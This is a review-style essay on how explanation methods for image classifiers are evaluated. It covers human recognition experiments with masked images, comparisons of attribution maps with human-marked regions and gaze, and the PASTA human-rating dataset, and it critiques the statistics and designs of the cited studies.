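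Fifty-eight people saw intact photographs, and 56 saw EMIs of the same 40 photographs at six pixel budgets. The team made the EMIs by applying SmoothGrad and Deconvolution, the top and bottom methods in the calibration ranking, to ConvNeXt, the network that behaved most like people on intact photographs. Fourteen people saw object-only images, in which the team had traced the object by hand and replaced everything else with grey.

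For the comparison with Bubbles, the team made one map per photograph by adding up the masks, with more weight on those with which people had done better than average, and blurring the result. They then kept only the highest-ranked part of each photograph and tested people on these images in seven further experiments, each keeping a different share, from 5% to 50%.

| What people saw | Accuracy | Consistency with intact photographs |
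|---|---|---|
| Object only | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| EMIs from SmoothGrad | 0.84 at the lowest (5% budget) | 0.40 at the lowest (10% budget) |
| Bubbles images | Lower than for EMIs at every budget compared | Lower than for EMIs on average (p = 0.07) |

The first row shows why accuracy alone misleads. People recognised the cut-out objects 93% of the time, so a method that only outlined the object would score very well on accuracy. But a consistency of 0.38 means that the images people found hardest as cut-outs were often not the ones they found hardest as full photographs. For example, a brown bear among brown trees might become easier to recognise when cut out, while a plane at an odd angle might become harder to recognise without the sky around it. Noise in the data is not enough to explain the low consistency, because the noise ceiling for this comparison is above 0.8.

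People also did well on the EMIs. Their accuracy with 5% of the pixels was 0.84, which is what someone would score by recognising about two thirds of the images and guessing the rest. But the lowest EMI consistency, 0.40 at the 10% budget, is practically the same as the object-only value, since a correlation of that size across 40 photographs has a standard error of about 0.14. Muzellec and colleagues take the object-only result to confirm that the presence of the object is a poor explanation of human recognition. By that standard, the EMIs at the 10% budget are a poor explanation too, although their consistency was higher at the other five budgets.

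The team also concludes that EMIs outperformed Bubbles. EMIs did better on accuracy at every budget (p = 0.016). For consistency, which matters more here, the one-sided p-value is 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Familiarity may explain some of the advantage in accuracy. The team reports 8,640 EMI trials from 56 people using only 40 photographs, so each person saw each photograph about four times on average, in different masked versions. Someone who had already seen the elephant at a 40% budget could recognise it at 5% from memory. The Bubbles images had 9,960 trials from seven groups with 143 people in total. If nobody belonged to more than one group, each person saw each photograph fewer than two times on average.

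SmoothGrad beat Deconvolution with human viewers. As the budget shrank, accuracy and consistency fell faster for Deconvolution, as the calibration had predicted. But a ranking of 12 methods contains 66 pairs, and people tested only one. A ranking unrelated to human vision would have got that pair right half the time. The human data don't help an engineer choose between, for example, integrated gradients and plain saliency.

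As in the calibration, there was no control with randomly chosen pixels. The team could get at least a rough control from data it already has, because the original Bubbles trials showed photographs through randomly placed windows.

### A network in place of people

MAPS takes less work than Bubbles only if nobody has to show the EMIs to people. Muzellec and colleagues therefore tested whether ConvNeXt's answers on its own EMIs could predict people's accuracies on intact photographs. The correlation between the two did not differ significantly from the correlation between people's accuracies on Bubbles images and on intact photographs (t(5) = 0.432, p = 0.684). They conclude that MAPS performs as well as Bubbles without new human trials.

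A non-significant difference is not evidence of equivalence, especially with only six pairs of values. With that t value, the 95% confidence interval extends almost six times the observed difference in each direction. If the observed difference was 0.02, the true difference could be anywhere from −0.10 to 0.14. To show equivalence, the team would have to set in advance the largest difference that is too small to matter, and then show that the whole interval lies within that limit in both directions. The six pairs also come from six pixel budgets applied to the same 40 photographs, so they aren't independent, and the true uncertainty is probably larger.

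The comparison between SmoothGrad and Deconvolution on this measure has a different problem, because the reported t and p values do not match. In the first version of the study, dated 14 October 2025, Muzellec and colleagues give t(5) = 1.888 with p = 0.009. That t value corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06 one-sided or 0.12 two-sided, and a one-sided p-value of 0.009 would need a t of about 3.5. If the t value is correct, the difference is not significant at the usual threshold. Muzellec and colleagues list the paper as under revision at *Communications Psychology*, so a later version may correct the error.

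Even if the statistics were perfect, it would be unclear how much this measure reveals about people. The team chose ConvNeXt because its answers on intact photographs resemble people's. If a mask leaves ConvNeXt's answers mostly unchanged, its answers on the masked images will also resemble people's, whichever pixels people use. A method can therefore score well just by keeping pixels that are sufficient for the network.

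### Monkeys and recordings from the brain

Muzellec and colleagues then repeated the analysis with two macaques. The monkeys did the same matching task on a touchscreen, after training on other pictures of the same ten categories. Across the 40 photographs, their accuracy correlated with people's at 0.79, so monkeys and people largely found the same photographs hard.

The network closest to the monkeys was a self-supervised ResNet-50, which learned its features from unlabelled pictures. Its answers matched the monkeys' accuracies better on SmoothGrad EMIs than on Deconvolution EMIs (t(5) = 2.79, p = 0.019). The paper's text names the ResNet-50 as the source of this result, but the figure caption names ConvNeXt.

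The team also recorded from electrode arrays in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that supports object recognition. They averaged the activity between 70 and 170 milliseconds after a photograph appeared, and used linear regression to predict each recording site's response to the intact photograph from the features the network computed for the masked version. The network's features kept most of the predictive power they had with intact photographs when the team used SmoothGrad EMIs, but lost it faster with Deconvolution EMIs (t(5) = 2.91, p = 0.017).

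Muzellec and colleagues read these results as evidence that the best explanations capture a logic that networks and primate brains share. But the analysis uses the monkeys' behaviour and brain activity only for intact photographs, so only the network's input differs between the two explanation methods. A mask that badly disrupts the network's features will make them worse at predicting almost anything, including neural activity. The simplest reading is that SmoothGrad's masks disrupt the network less than Deconvolution's do.

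The claim about primate vision would be much stronger if the monkeys had looked at the EMIs and their neurons had responded as they did to the intact photographs. The team acknowledges that causal validation in the brain has yet to be done, and suggests silencing the neural regions that correspond to the features an EMI marks. For now, the human EMI experiment is the only part of MAPS that uses a living observer's reaction to the masks as evidence.

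### Masked faces

The idea of showing people only the highest-ranked pixels is older than MAPS. In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, Biessmann and Refiano (2019) asked 62 people whether partly masked faces looked angry or happy, with "I don't know" as a third option. They made the masks by applying three explanation methods to an emotion-recognition network: the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the class score backwards through the network and divides each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it. They showed each face in ten steps, from 5% to 60% of the pixels.

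People answered most accurately with guided backpropagation, followed by LRP and then the plain gradient. The gap was widest when about 15% of the pixels were visible, and it had closed once about half the face was visible. When few pixels were visible, almost twice as many people gave an answer with guided backpropagation as with the gradient.

Biessmann and Refiano then gave the same masked faces to the network. No method was consistently best, and at some budgets the gradient, which had been the worst method for people, worked best. They conclude that measures that don't involve people do not capture how useful an explanation is to a person.

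That conclusion is plausible, but their network was too inaccurate to produce a clear ranking. It classified 59% of the full faces correctly, while always answering "happy" would have been right 61% of the time. It had learned too little about the task to provide much evidence about which pixels matter for it.

The weak network also makes the human ranking harder to interpret. People could recognise emotions from the maps of a network that mostly failed to recognise them, so they were probably responding to something other than what it had learned. Guided backpropagation may have ranked first because it traces eyes and mouths well, regardless of how the network uses them. Its maps stayed the same when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights.

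Biessmann and Refiano also noticed that when the network was wrong, people who saw guided backpropagation masks tended to give the same wrong answer more often. They interpret this as a bias towards the algorithm. But these people also chose "I don't know" less often, and with only two emotions to choose from, any wrong answer they gave about a face the network had misclassified had to match the network's.

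### Different pixels, similar recognition

*Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (Dawoud, Samek and colleagues, 2023) turned the task into a guessing game. Players started with an almost black picture, saw more of it every four seconds in order of importance, and typed what they thought it was. The game used 102 photographs from 17 categories. Seventy-six people signed up and played 3,836 rounds.

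The order of the pixels came from occlusion, LRP or ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of a picture with prototypes it has learned. For a human baseline, Dawoud and colleagues used maps from ClickMe, an online game in which people mark the parts of a picture that matter for recognising it.

| Source of the map | Rounds with correct recognition | Average pixels shown | Photographs on which the method needed the fewest pixels |
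|---|---|---|---|
| ClickMe | 81% | 3,007 | (baseline) |
| LRP | 84% | 3,332 | 35 |
| Occlusion | 75% | 3,146 | 50 |
| ProtoPNet | 88% | 4,662 | 17 |

The three methods rank in opposite orders on recognition rate and in the last column. ProtoPNet has the highest recognition rate but is the most economical method on the fewest photographs, and the reverse is true of occlusion. Part of the reason is that ProtoPNet could reveal up to a sixth of each picture, while the limit for the others was usually about a tenth. Dawoud and colleagues conclude that all the methods offer people nearly the same understanding. That seems generous to occlusion, since players failed twice as often with it as with ProtoPNet.

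Their more interesting finding is that LRP's maps correlated only weakly with the ClickMe maps, while those from occlusion and ProtoPNet often had no correlation with them or a slightly negative one. People therefore recognised the photographs at roughly similar rates from quite different sets of pixels. A photograph usually contains several sets of pixels that are each enough for recognition, so high accuracy on one is weak evidence that people rely on it when they see the whole picture. This is a good reason to measure consistency, as MAPS does, and not just accuracy.

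### A ranking that reverses with the type of photograph

In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (2024), Müller, Thoß and colleagues at the Dresden University of Technology tested whether one method is best for every kind of picture. They used 20 photographs each of objects (lighthouses and windmills), indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms) and landscapes (deserts and wheat fields), and showed only the most important 5% of each photograph.

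Two of the masks came from explanations of a ResNet-152 network, one made with Grad-CAM and the other with XRAI. XRAI combines integrated gradients with a division of the picture into regions, so it highlights whole regions instead of scattered pixels. The other two masks came from people in an earlier study, who either looked at the important areas while an eye tracker recorded their gaze or drew an outline around those areas.

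Participants read a label such as "desert", then saw a fragment and decided whether it matched. In the first experiment, the wrong labels could come from any category, and people could often answer by elimination. Someone who sees a dark square may not recognise it as a computer monitor but can still tell that it isn't a desert. In the second experiment, with 24 new participants, the wrong label always came from the same type of scene, so a fragment of an office might follow the label "dining room". (MAPS pairs each object with all nine others, which leaves room for the same kind of elimination.) The error rates in the second experiment were:

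| Source of the fragment | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Drawn outlines | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% |

People made twice as many errors with Grad-CAM as with XRAI when identifying objects, but almost three times as many with XRAI as with Grad-CAM when identifying indoor scenes. The difference for landscapes was not significant. Neither was the difference across all the photographs, where the two methods had average error rates of 12.0% and 14.4%. The overall average hides the differences between categories, and an experimenter who tested only objects such as lighthouses and windmills would have recommended XRAI for every kind of image.

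The order may have reversed because of which fragments each method selected. Grad-CAM often marked the lower part of a lighthouse and its surroundings but missed the more distinctive top. XRAI favoured single regions with clear edges, such as a chair seat or a monitor, which on their own do little to identify a room, while Grad-CAM tended to pick the dishes on a dining table. When 32 participants rated how well each fragment depicted its category, their ratings showed the same reversal.

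All the photographs in MAPS belong to object categories, so its ranking could be different for scenes such as kitchens or beaches. People may also do better or worse with a method's masks because of how the masks look, even if the method has identified the right evidence. Müller and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Lu and colleagues in which people classified pictures more accurately from connected regions than from scattered pixels.

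Müller and colleagues also gave the fragments to the network. For objects, its five best guesses included the correct label for 80% of the fragments from drawn outlines, 50% of those from XRAI, 35% of those from eye movements and 30% of those from Grad-CAM. The network did better with outlines people had drawn than with either explanation of its own decisions. Unlike the network, people had found the fragments from drawings and eye movements about equally easy.

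Müller and colleagues conclude that people and the network largely agreed about the two explanation methods, and for objects they did. For landscapes, the agreement rests on three correct answers out of 20 with Grad-CAM and none with XRAI. For indoor scenes, the network recognised none of the 5% fragments, and with larger fragments it did better with XRAI, the method that had given people more trouble. People and a network can therefore favour different methods on the same photographs, which is a reason for caution about using a network's answers on masked images in place of people's.

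## Comparison with regions that people mark or look at

Recognition experiments need new viewers for each new explanation method. Researchers can instead collect the human data once. People draw boxes or outlines around objects, mark the areas that seem most important, or look at pictures while an eye tracker follows their gaze. A program can then compare any attribution map of the same pictures with the stored human regions, with very little effort and without querying the model again.

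The design assumes that the human region shows what a good explanation should mark. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) treats the region only as a proxy because a classifier may also use an object's surroundings, as Petsiuk and colleagues warned. An outline doesn't fully show what people use either, as the object-only images in MAPS suggested.

### Measuring the match

Researchers use four main kinds of score:

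- Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels that lie in both the map and the human region, divided by the number that lie in at least one of them.
- The pointing game, which Petsiuk and colleagues used to test RISE, gives a point if the map's highest point falls inside the region.
- The share of attribution inside the region is the sum of the scores inside it divided by the sum of all the scores. If the map only separates marked pixels from unmarked ones, this is its precision.
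- The Hausdorff distance takes the marked pixel farthest from the region and the region pixel farthest from any marked pixel, and reports the larger of the two distances. A single stray pixel in a corner can decide it.

These scores can disagree about simple maps. Suppose the human region has 10 pixels. Map A marks 4 pixels, all inside the region, and map B marks 20, including all 10 in the region.

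| | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels marked | 4 | 20 |
| Marked pixels inside the region | 4 | 10 |
| IoU | 4/10 = 0.4 | 10/20 = 0.5 |
| Precision | 4/4 = 1.0 | 10/20 = 0.5 |

Map B has the higher overlap (IoU), but map A is more precise. If the marked region is a whole dog and the network needed only the eyes and nose, map A could show everything the network used and still have the lower IoU.

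The conflict disappears if every map marks exactly as many pixels as the region contains, a rule that *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses for disturbances in electrical signals. If the region has L pixels and h of the map's L pixels fall inside it, precision is h/L and IoU is h/(2L − h). Both rise with h, so they always rank maps in the same order. But map A would then have to mark six more pixels, even if they had no effect on the network's output.

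The scores also depend on the size of the region. A map of random noise puts about 60% of its attribution inside a region that covers 60% of the picture, so a share of 0.6 is no better than chance for such a close-up, though it is excellent for a small bird. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) points out that when a forest fills a whole satellite image, any map gets a perfect score for its top pixels.

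Distance-based scores have the same problem. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2024) uses the earth mover's distance, which measures how much of a map's attribution has to move, and how far, to match the correct region. The distance is converted to a score where 1 is perfect. Random maps averaged between 0.70 and 0.875, so a method that scores 0.85 may be no better than a random map.

### How the scoring set-up changes the ranking

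*Unpacking the Evaluators* (Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia, 2026) studies these choices systematically. It describes each evaluation as a combination of explanation method, region type, metric, soft or hard scoring, and threshold. Soft scoring uses the map's actual values. Hard scoring keeps only the highest-ranked pixels (10% in the main comparison) and treats them as equal.

They started from one mask per object and derived four types of region from it: the full area, its boundary, a box around it, and a small point near its centre. They compared four explanation methods: saliency, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's soft blob by the fine lines of guided backpropagation. The four data sets were:

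- 1,400 synthetic pictures of circles, squares and triangles
- 1,400 synthetic volumes containing spheres, cubes and pyramids
- 6,000 slices from brain scans, including 1,000 test slices with annotations
- 1,110 chest scans, of which 50 had annotations they could use

Karagoz and colleagues put IoU, the pointing game, the share inside and the Hausdorff distance on a common scale and averaged them. For each type of region, the published averages of the four methods sum to zero, so each average measures how a method did relative to the other three. This table gives the method with the highest average. Where two names appear, the first is for soft scoring and the second is for hard scoring.

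| Data set | Full area | Boundary | Box | Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D shapes | Integrated gradients | Guided Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients → Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients |
| 3D shapes | Integrated gradients → Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients → Guided Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients → Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Brain scans | Guided Grad-CAM → Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM → Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM → Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM → Grad-CAM |
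| Chest scans | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency → Grad-CAM |

Switching from soft to hard scoring changed the winner in nine of the 16 cases. The most extreme case was integrated gradients on the boundaries of the 3D shapes. Its average was the best of the four methods with soft scoring (1.40) and the worst with hard scoring (−0.80), although the network and the maps were the same. One likely reason is that soft scoring gives most of the weight to a few very strong pixels, while hard scoring counts every pixel in the top 10% equally.

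The type of region matters too. With soft scoring on the 2D shapes, integrated gradients won on three types of region, but Guided Grad-CAM won on boundaries. The data set made an even bigger difference. Saliency came last in every set-up on the 2D shapes and first in seven of eight on the chest scans. (Each data set also had its own network, so the change could come from either.)

Karagoz and colleagues compare the orders produced by soft and hard scoring using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Tau was 0.67 for the 2D shapes, 0.42 for both the 3D shapes and the brain scans, and −0.17 for the chest scans. The best type of region changed for one of the four methods on the 2D shapes and the brain scans, two on the 3D shapes and three on the chest scans.

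These figures rank the types of region within each method, not the methods themselves. Those rankings look fairly stable on the brain scans and least stable on the chest scans. For an engineer choosing a method, the chest scans gave the more stable result, because the top-ranked method changed for only one type of region there and for every type on the brain scans.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the instability. When Karagoz and colleagues resampled the test images 1,000 times, the soft-scoring results mostly held, although they were less certain for the 50 chest scans. The researchers also varied the threshold for hard scoring from 1% to 100% of the pixels. The pointing game results barely changed, because the game uses only the highest point. IoU and the share inside changed moderately, and the Hausdorff distance changed most.

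They recommend matching the metric to the kind of map a method produces, such as overlap for compact blobs, and point-based scores or the share of the map inside the marked region for scattered maps. That makes sense for describing a single method, but it would bias a ranking, because each method would get the test that suits it best. It would be better to choose the test to fit the purpose, before anyone sees the scores. A surgeon who needs the edge of a tumour has a reason to compare boundaries, while a radiologist who wants to know where to look first has a reason to use the pointing game, and they may well end up with different methods.

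### Importance maps and gaze

An outline of a dog gives every pixel inside it equal weight, but people care more about the face than the flank. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, therefore asked ten people per image to circle the areas that best represented the object. They overlaid the ten drawings to make a map in which a pixel scores higher if more people included it. The collection covers 1,100 photographs and 400 texts.

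They tested the idea on 100 photographs of cats and dogs, using Grad-CAM maps from one network. They scored each map by its average pixel-by-pixel difference from the human reference, which requires no threshold, and asked 200 other people to rate the Grad-CAM maps. Scores based on graded human maps correlated at 0.43 with the ratings, compared with 0.27 for scores based on plain outlines. The graded maps are the better reference for predicting what people approve of, but scores based on them account for only about 18% of the variation in the ratings.

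Mohseni and colleagues also deleted everything outside the object's outline from the graded maps to remove accidental marks, so a lead or a kennel could never count as evidence for "dog", even if all ten people had circled it. They say that their benchmark doesn't measure whether an explanation is faithful to the model. They assume that it is faithful and test whether it looks right.

Recording gaze spares people from having to decide what to mark, but where they look depends on what they are trying to do. *HumanVQA* (2026) used webcams to record people's gaze as they answered questions about pictures, and compared the results with maps from D-RISE, a relative of RISE that only needs to query the model. In its examples, people who saw the picture before the question looked around widely, while people who read the question first concentrated on the relevant part. The models' maps also ranged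 from diffuse to concentrated. A method that produces compact maps would therefore probably agree better with the second group than with the first, even for the same pictures and model.

Even a perfect record of what people find important answers only one question about a picture. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a husky. A map that answers "Why a dog?" should highlight general dog features, while a map that answers "Why a husky?" should highlight the blue eyes and fur pattern. An outline of the whole animal suits the first question better, so a method that answers the second question well can lose points when it is scored against that outline.

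*There is More to Attention* (2025) scores explanations against gaze and argues that this kind of agreement should take precedence over other criteria, because maps are meant for people to interpret. However, people also want maps to show what the model uses, not only to be easy to read. If maps were ranked by agreement with gaze, the best one for the snow-detecting wolf classifier would hide the snow.

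### Choosing a metric by popular vote

If metrics disagree, one option is to keep the one whose ranking is closest to people's ranking. Costa, Moura and Alvim (2026) tried this in *How Can One Choose the Best CAM-Based Explainability Method*, comparing nine class-activation methods, the family that includes Grad-CAM, on a ResNet-50 network. They started with 20 photographs of Chihuahuas and dropped three that the network had misclassified.

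Fifty people drew a box around the dog in each of the remaining 17 photographs, and Costa and colleagues combined the boxes for each photograph into a graded map. They ranked the nine methods by the distance between each method's map and the human map, using 12 distance measures. Another 50 people saw all nine maps of each photograph and picked the one that best explained the most important parts of the Chihuahua. Costa and colleagues compared the rankings using rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to agreement near the top.

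The two best distances were Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute differences between pixels) and correlation distance (one minus the correlation between the maps), but each came closest to the human ranking on only six of the 17 photographs. The earth mover's distance came closest on five and several others on four, so different results on a couple of photographs could have changed which distances did best. The study also covers only one breed of dog and one network.

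Costa and colleagues report that Grad-CAM did worst in the human vote, with 54 of the 850 votes. But a variant called X-Grad-CAM, which got 55 votes, had exactly the same distances as Grad-CAM on every photograph. The two methods almost certainly produced identical maps, so the votes for those maps were split between two entries. Together they got 109 votes, which would have put a single entry in fourth place, ahead of LayerCAM with 87. Yet Costa and colleagues list LayerCAM among the three best methods, because it came first on four photographs.

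The suspected software bug may not exist. ResNet-50 averages each grid in its last convolutional layer before it computes the class score, so the gradient is the same at every position in a grid. If the maps came from that layer, as is usual, the two methods' formulas give identical weights. Anyone who runs such a vote should remove duplicate maps first, or ask people to rate each map separately.

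### Why edge detectors score well

Clark and colleagues compared 16 explanation methods with procedures that don't use the model. They generated small grey images whose class depends on Tetris shapes, so they knew the correct region without needing people to mark it. One of the procedures was the Laplace filter, a simple edge detector that compares each pixel with its neighbours and marks abrupt changes.

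The Laplace filter beat nearly all the explanation methods in two kinds of task when the background was smooth. In one, the shapes appeared at random positions and angles. In the other, both shapes were always present, and the class depended on whether they had the same or opposite brightness.

The filter marked the right region without any information about the network or even the class. This is probably because Clark and colleagues had blurred the background noise much more than the shapes, so the sharpest edges in the image belonged to the shapes.

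A map can therefore score highly without containing any information about the model. This is a particular worry with photographs, because the objects that people outline often have sharp edges and stand out from the background. An edge filter takes almost no compute and should be part of every such comparison. If a method doesn't score higher than the filter, its score is no evidence that its maps reflect anything about the model.

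Real explanation methods seem to share some of the filter's behaviour. *Feature salience* (2026) describes an experiment with translucent watermarks on photographs. Some networks were trained on photographs without watermarks, some on photographs where the watermark revealed the class, and some on photographs where it was irrelevant. Five popular attribution methods behaved much like edge filters, giving the watermarked areas extra importance in all three cases. The presence of a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in importance. Whether the watermark was informative explained at most 3%, although this clearly affected how the networks performed.

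Designing the data so that the correct region is known doesn't completely solve the problem of faithfulness either. Clark and colleagues penalize a map for marking pixels that have no statistical connection to the class, but a network can make good use of such pixels. For example, it could use the brightness of the background to correct for the lighting on the object. A map that marked the background would then be faithful to the network and still be penalized. This penalty makes sense for a scientist who wants to know which features are related to a disease, but not for an engineer who wants to know what the network used.

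### Judging the method or judging the model

Researchers treat the same score as a grade for the explanation method when they compare several methods on one model, and as a grade for the model when they apply one method to several models.

Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, use this comparison to judge models. In one experiment, they added a small coloured square to the corner of images of handwritten digits. They trained one network on images where the colour indicated the digit, and another on images where the colour was random. On test images of the first kind, both networks were at least 98% accurate. On test images with random colours, the first network's accuracy fell to 46%.

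Bang and colleagues computed saliency maps for both networks. For the network that had to read the digits, the highest point fell on the digit in 70% of images. For the network that could rely on the colour, it fell on the digit in only 5% of images and on the square in 94%. The low agreement with the human region revealed a fault in the network, so using it to grade the explanation method would have penalised the method for correctly finding that fault.

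Models can differ greatly even when nobody has planted a shortcut. Bang and colleagues trained three copies of a network to recognise smiles in the same set of photographs, and all three were 92% or 93% accurate. The highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the mouth in 84% of photographs for the first copy, 0.2% for the second and 39% for the third. The second copy's maps pointed to the nose more than half the time. An engineer who graded Grad-CAM by how often it found the mouth would therefore have rated it very high or very low depending on which copy they tested.

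The method affects the score just as strongly. When Bang and colleagues scored 195 image classifiers against boxes around the objects, IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with saliency maps. With Grad-CAM, which they could apply to 150 of the classifiers, it ranged from 0.1 to 0.6. A score of 0.15 is therefore near the top for one method and near the bottom for the other. They advise comparing models only with the same explanation method, and even then not comparing convolutional networks with transformers, whose saliency maps tend to break up into rectangular patches. (IoU and the pointing game ranked the classifiers in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90, so the choice of metric may matter less for ranking models than for ranking methods.)

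*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) compares several kinds of network with human gaze but uses a different explanation method for each kind. A low score might therefore mean that the network relies on the wrong regions or that its explanation method is worse. A similar confusion appears in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025), which lists the pointing game and IoU as measures of fidelity to the model, although both compare a map only with a human annotation.

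Two studies of models that answer questions about pictures reached opposite conclusions. The earlier study found a correlation of −0.20 between a model's attribution maps and maps of human attention, and concluded that such models attend to very different regions from people. Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, got a correlation of 0.25 with a new explanation method and blamed the earlier result on the old one. But Shen also used a different model and possibly different pictures, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the method, the model or the pictures made the difference.

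Shen's own experiment is more informative, because it applies six explanation methods to one model. The correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.25, and a single method went from −0.15 to 0.17 when Shen restricted it to the model's last 12 layers, so the method evidently matters a great deal. But it would be circular to choose the method that agrees best with people and then conclude from its maps that the model agrees with people. A separate test by Shen gives better evidence that the model agrees with people. Hiding the patches people had marked lowered the model's confidence slightly more than hiding the patches the new method had marked.

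One score can't grade both the method and the model, because different combinations of the two produce the same result. Take one classifier that recognises huskies by the animal and another that recognises them by the snow, and compare their maps with an outline of the animal:

| | Classifier uses the animal | Classifier uses the snow |
|---|---|---|
| Method reports what the classifier used | High score | Low score |
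| Method always outlines the animal | High score | High score |

A high score is consistent with three of the four combinations of method and classifier. Averaging over the two classifiers doesn't help, because the method that ignores both classifiers gets the higher average. A researcher can't grade the method without knowing what the classifier used, or grade the classifier without trusting the method.

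The experiment with the coloured squares avoids this circularity because the drop in accuracy shows what each network relied on, independently of any map. A good method should mark the square for one network and the digit for the other, and the saliency maps mostly did. An edge filter would fail this test, as it would fail ReCo. But the test requires control over training, which outsiders rarely have with a commercial model.

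## Ratings of explanations and models trained to imitate the raters

Rating a finished explanation requires no control over training and no access to the model. People see the input, the model's output and the explanation, and rate how good the explanation is. Anyone who can take screenshots of a commercial system and the explanations it displays could run such a study.

In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the largest collection of human ratings of explanations. Their project, PASTA, also includes a scorer that predicts how people would rate a new explanation.

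### What PASTA asked

Kazmierczak and colleagues took 250 pictures from each of four collections, which cover indoor scenes, everyday objects and animals, pets and cars, and historic buildings. They applied 20 explanation methods to seven networks, which gave 46 combinations because not every method works with every network. Fourteen methods produce attribution maps. The other six are concept-based, meaning they explain a prediction with a weighted list of named features, such as "muzzle" or "pointed arch".

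Annotators rated about 21 of the 46 explanations for each picture. Five people answered six questions about each explanation, for a total of 633,000 ratings. With only 24 annotators, that is about 26,000 answers per person. (The longer 2024 version by Kazmierczak and colleagues gives each annotator's task as 147 explanations, which would produce only about 21,000 ratings altogether, so 147 may have been the size of one batch.)

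The annotators answered these questions on a scale from 1 to 5:

1. Is the explanation consistent with how I would explain the predicted class?
2. Can the explanation be trusted overall?
3. Is it easy to understand?
4. Could many people understand it, whatever their age, gender, country or culture?
5. After a slight change to the picture that leaves the prediction the same, how much has the explanation changed?
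6. After a strong change that alters the prediction, how much has the explanation changed?

The annotators could not check what the model had used, although the second question seems to be about the model. Their average answers to the first two questions differ by at most 0.02 points for nearly every combination of method and network. They apparently trusted an explanation when it matched their own reasoning.

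Across all the explanations, ratings averaged about 2.8 on the first two questions and about 3.5 on the next two. Kazmierczak and colleagues conclude that current methods are better at producing clear displays than at conveying how the model behaves. The ratings support the claim about clear displays, but a low rating on the first question could equally come from a faithful explanation of a network that reasons differently from people.

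*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of evaluation: subjective user measures, objective user measures and mathematical metrics. It applies all three to LIME, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, in a study where each of 166 people saw maps from only one method. PASTA's questions are all subjective measures, because they record what people think of an explanation. A separate test would be needed to show whether the explanation helps people do anything better.

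### Which explanations people preferred

FullGrad, which combines gradients from the input and the intermediate layers, got the highest average on the first question when applied to ResNet-50. But the ratings depended heavily on the network:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FullGrad | 3.50 | 2.28 | (not tested) |
| Grad-CAM | 3.22 | 2.63 | 2.40 |
| EigenCAM | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.27 |
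| EigenGradCAM | 3.09 | 2.00 | 2.73 |
| SHAP | 3.00 | 3.10 | 3.14 |
| LIME | 2.51 | 3.00 | 2.75 |

On ResNet-50, LIME had the lowest average rating of all 13 methods, so an engineer who used those ratings would avoid it and choose FullGrad. But on ViT-B, a vision transformer, LIME did much better than FullGrad. Kazmierczak and colleagues also name LIME and SHAP as favourites, because both often appear among the 12 techniques that each annotator rated highest.

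EigenCAM's steady ratings suggest that approval doesn't reliably measure how much a map reveals about a model's decision. EigenCAM finds the strongest pattern in a late layer's activations without using the predicted class's score, so its map doesn't depend on the label. EigenGradCAM adds gradients, which do depend on the class, and its ratings were lower on all three networks. The lower ratings could be due to noisy gradients in transformers, but they also show that people can prefer a map with less information about the decision.

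Kazmierczak and colleagues report that people preferred attribution maps to concept-based explanations on the first five questions. The averages in their appendix hardly support this for the first question. The 38 combinations that produce maps average about 2.83, and the eight concept-based ones about 2.84. Maps averaged about 3.15 on ResNet-50 but scored lower than the concept-based explanations on ViT-B and CLIP. The choice of network therefore seems to have mattered more than the format.

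Appearance matters in smaller studies too. For *ShapBPT* (2026), 20 people ranked four maps of the same picture, shown side by side, from most to least helpful. Discussions afterwards showed that their preference was based on clear, crisp presentation. A sharp map is easier to read, but its sharpness is not evidence that it reflects the model, since an edge detector produces sharp output without using the model at all.

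### Predicting the ratings

The PASTA-score is meant to replace the annotators when someone wants to evaluate new explanations. It works like this:

1. Lay the attribution map over the picture as a coloured heatmap, as the annotators saw it. For a concept-based explanation, write the 15 most important concepts as text.
2. Pass the result through a vision-language model, a network trained to relate pictures to text, which turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding.
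3. Add the label that the explained model predicted.
4. Feed everything into a small neural network that outputs a rating.

Only the small network in step 4 learns from PASTA's data. Its target is the most common of the five human ratings, and training minimises

L = L_similarity + 0.001 × L_error + 0.01 × L_ranking

The first term compares the overall pattern of predicted and human ratings, and the second is the mean squared error. The third penalises pairs of explanations that the scorer ranks in the wrong order. For human ratings m₁ and m₂ and predictions p₁ and p₂, the penalty is max(0, −(p₁ − p₂)(m₁ − m₂)), which is zero when the predicted order is right. If people gave two explanations 4 and 2 but the scorer predicted 2.5 and 3, the penalty is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

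None of these steps queries the model being explained, so for the same picture and label, a map that marks a husky's muzzle gets the same PASTA-score whether the classifier relied on the animal or the snow.

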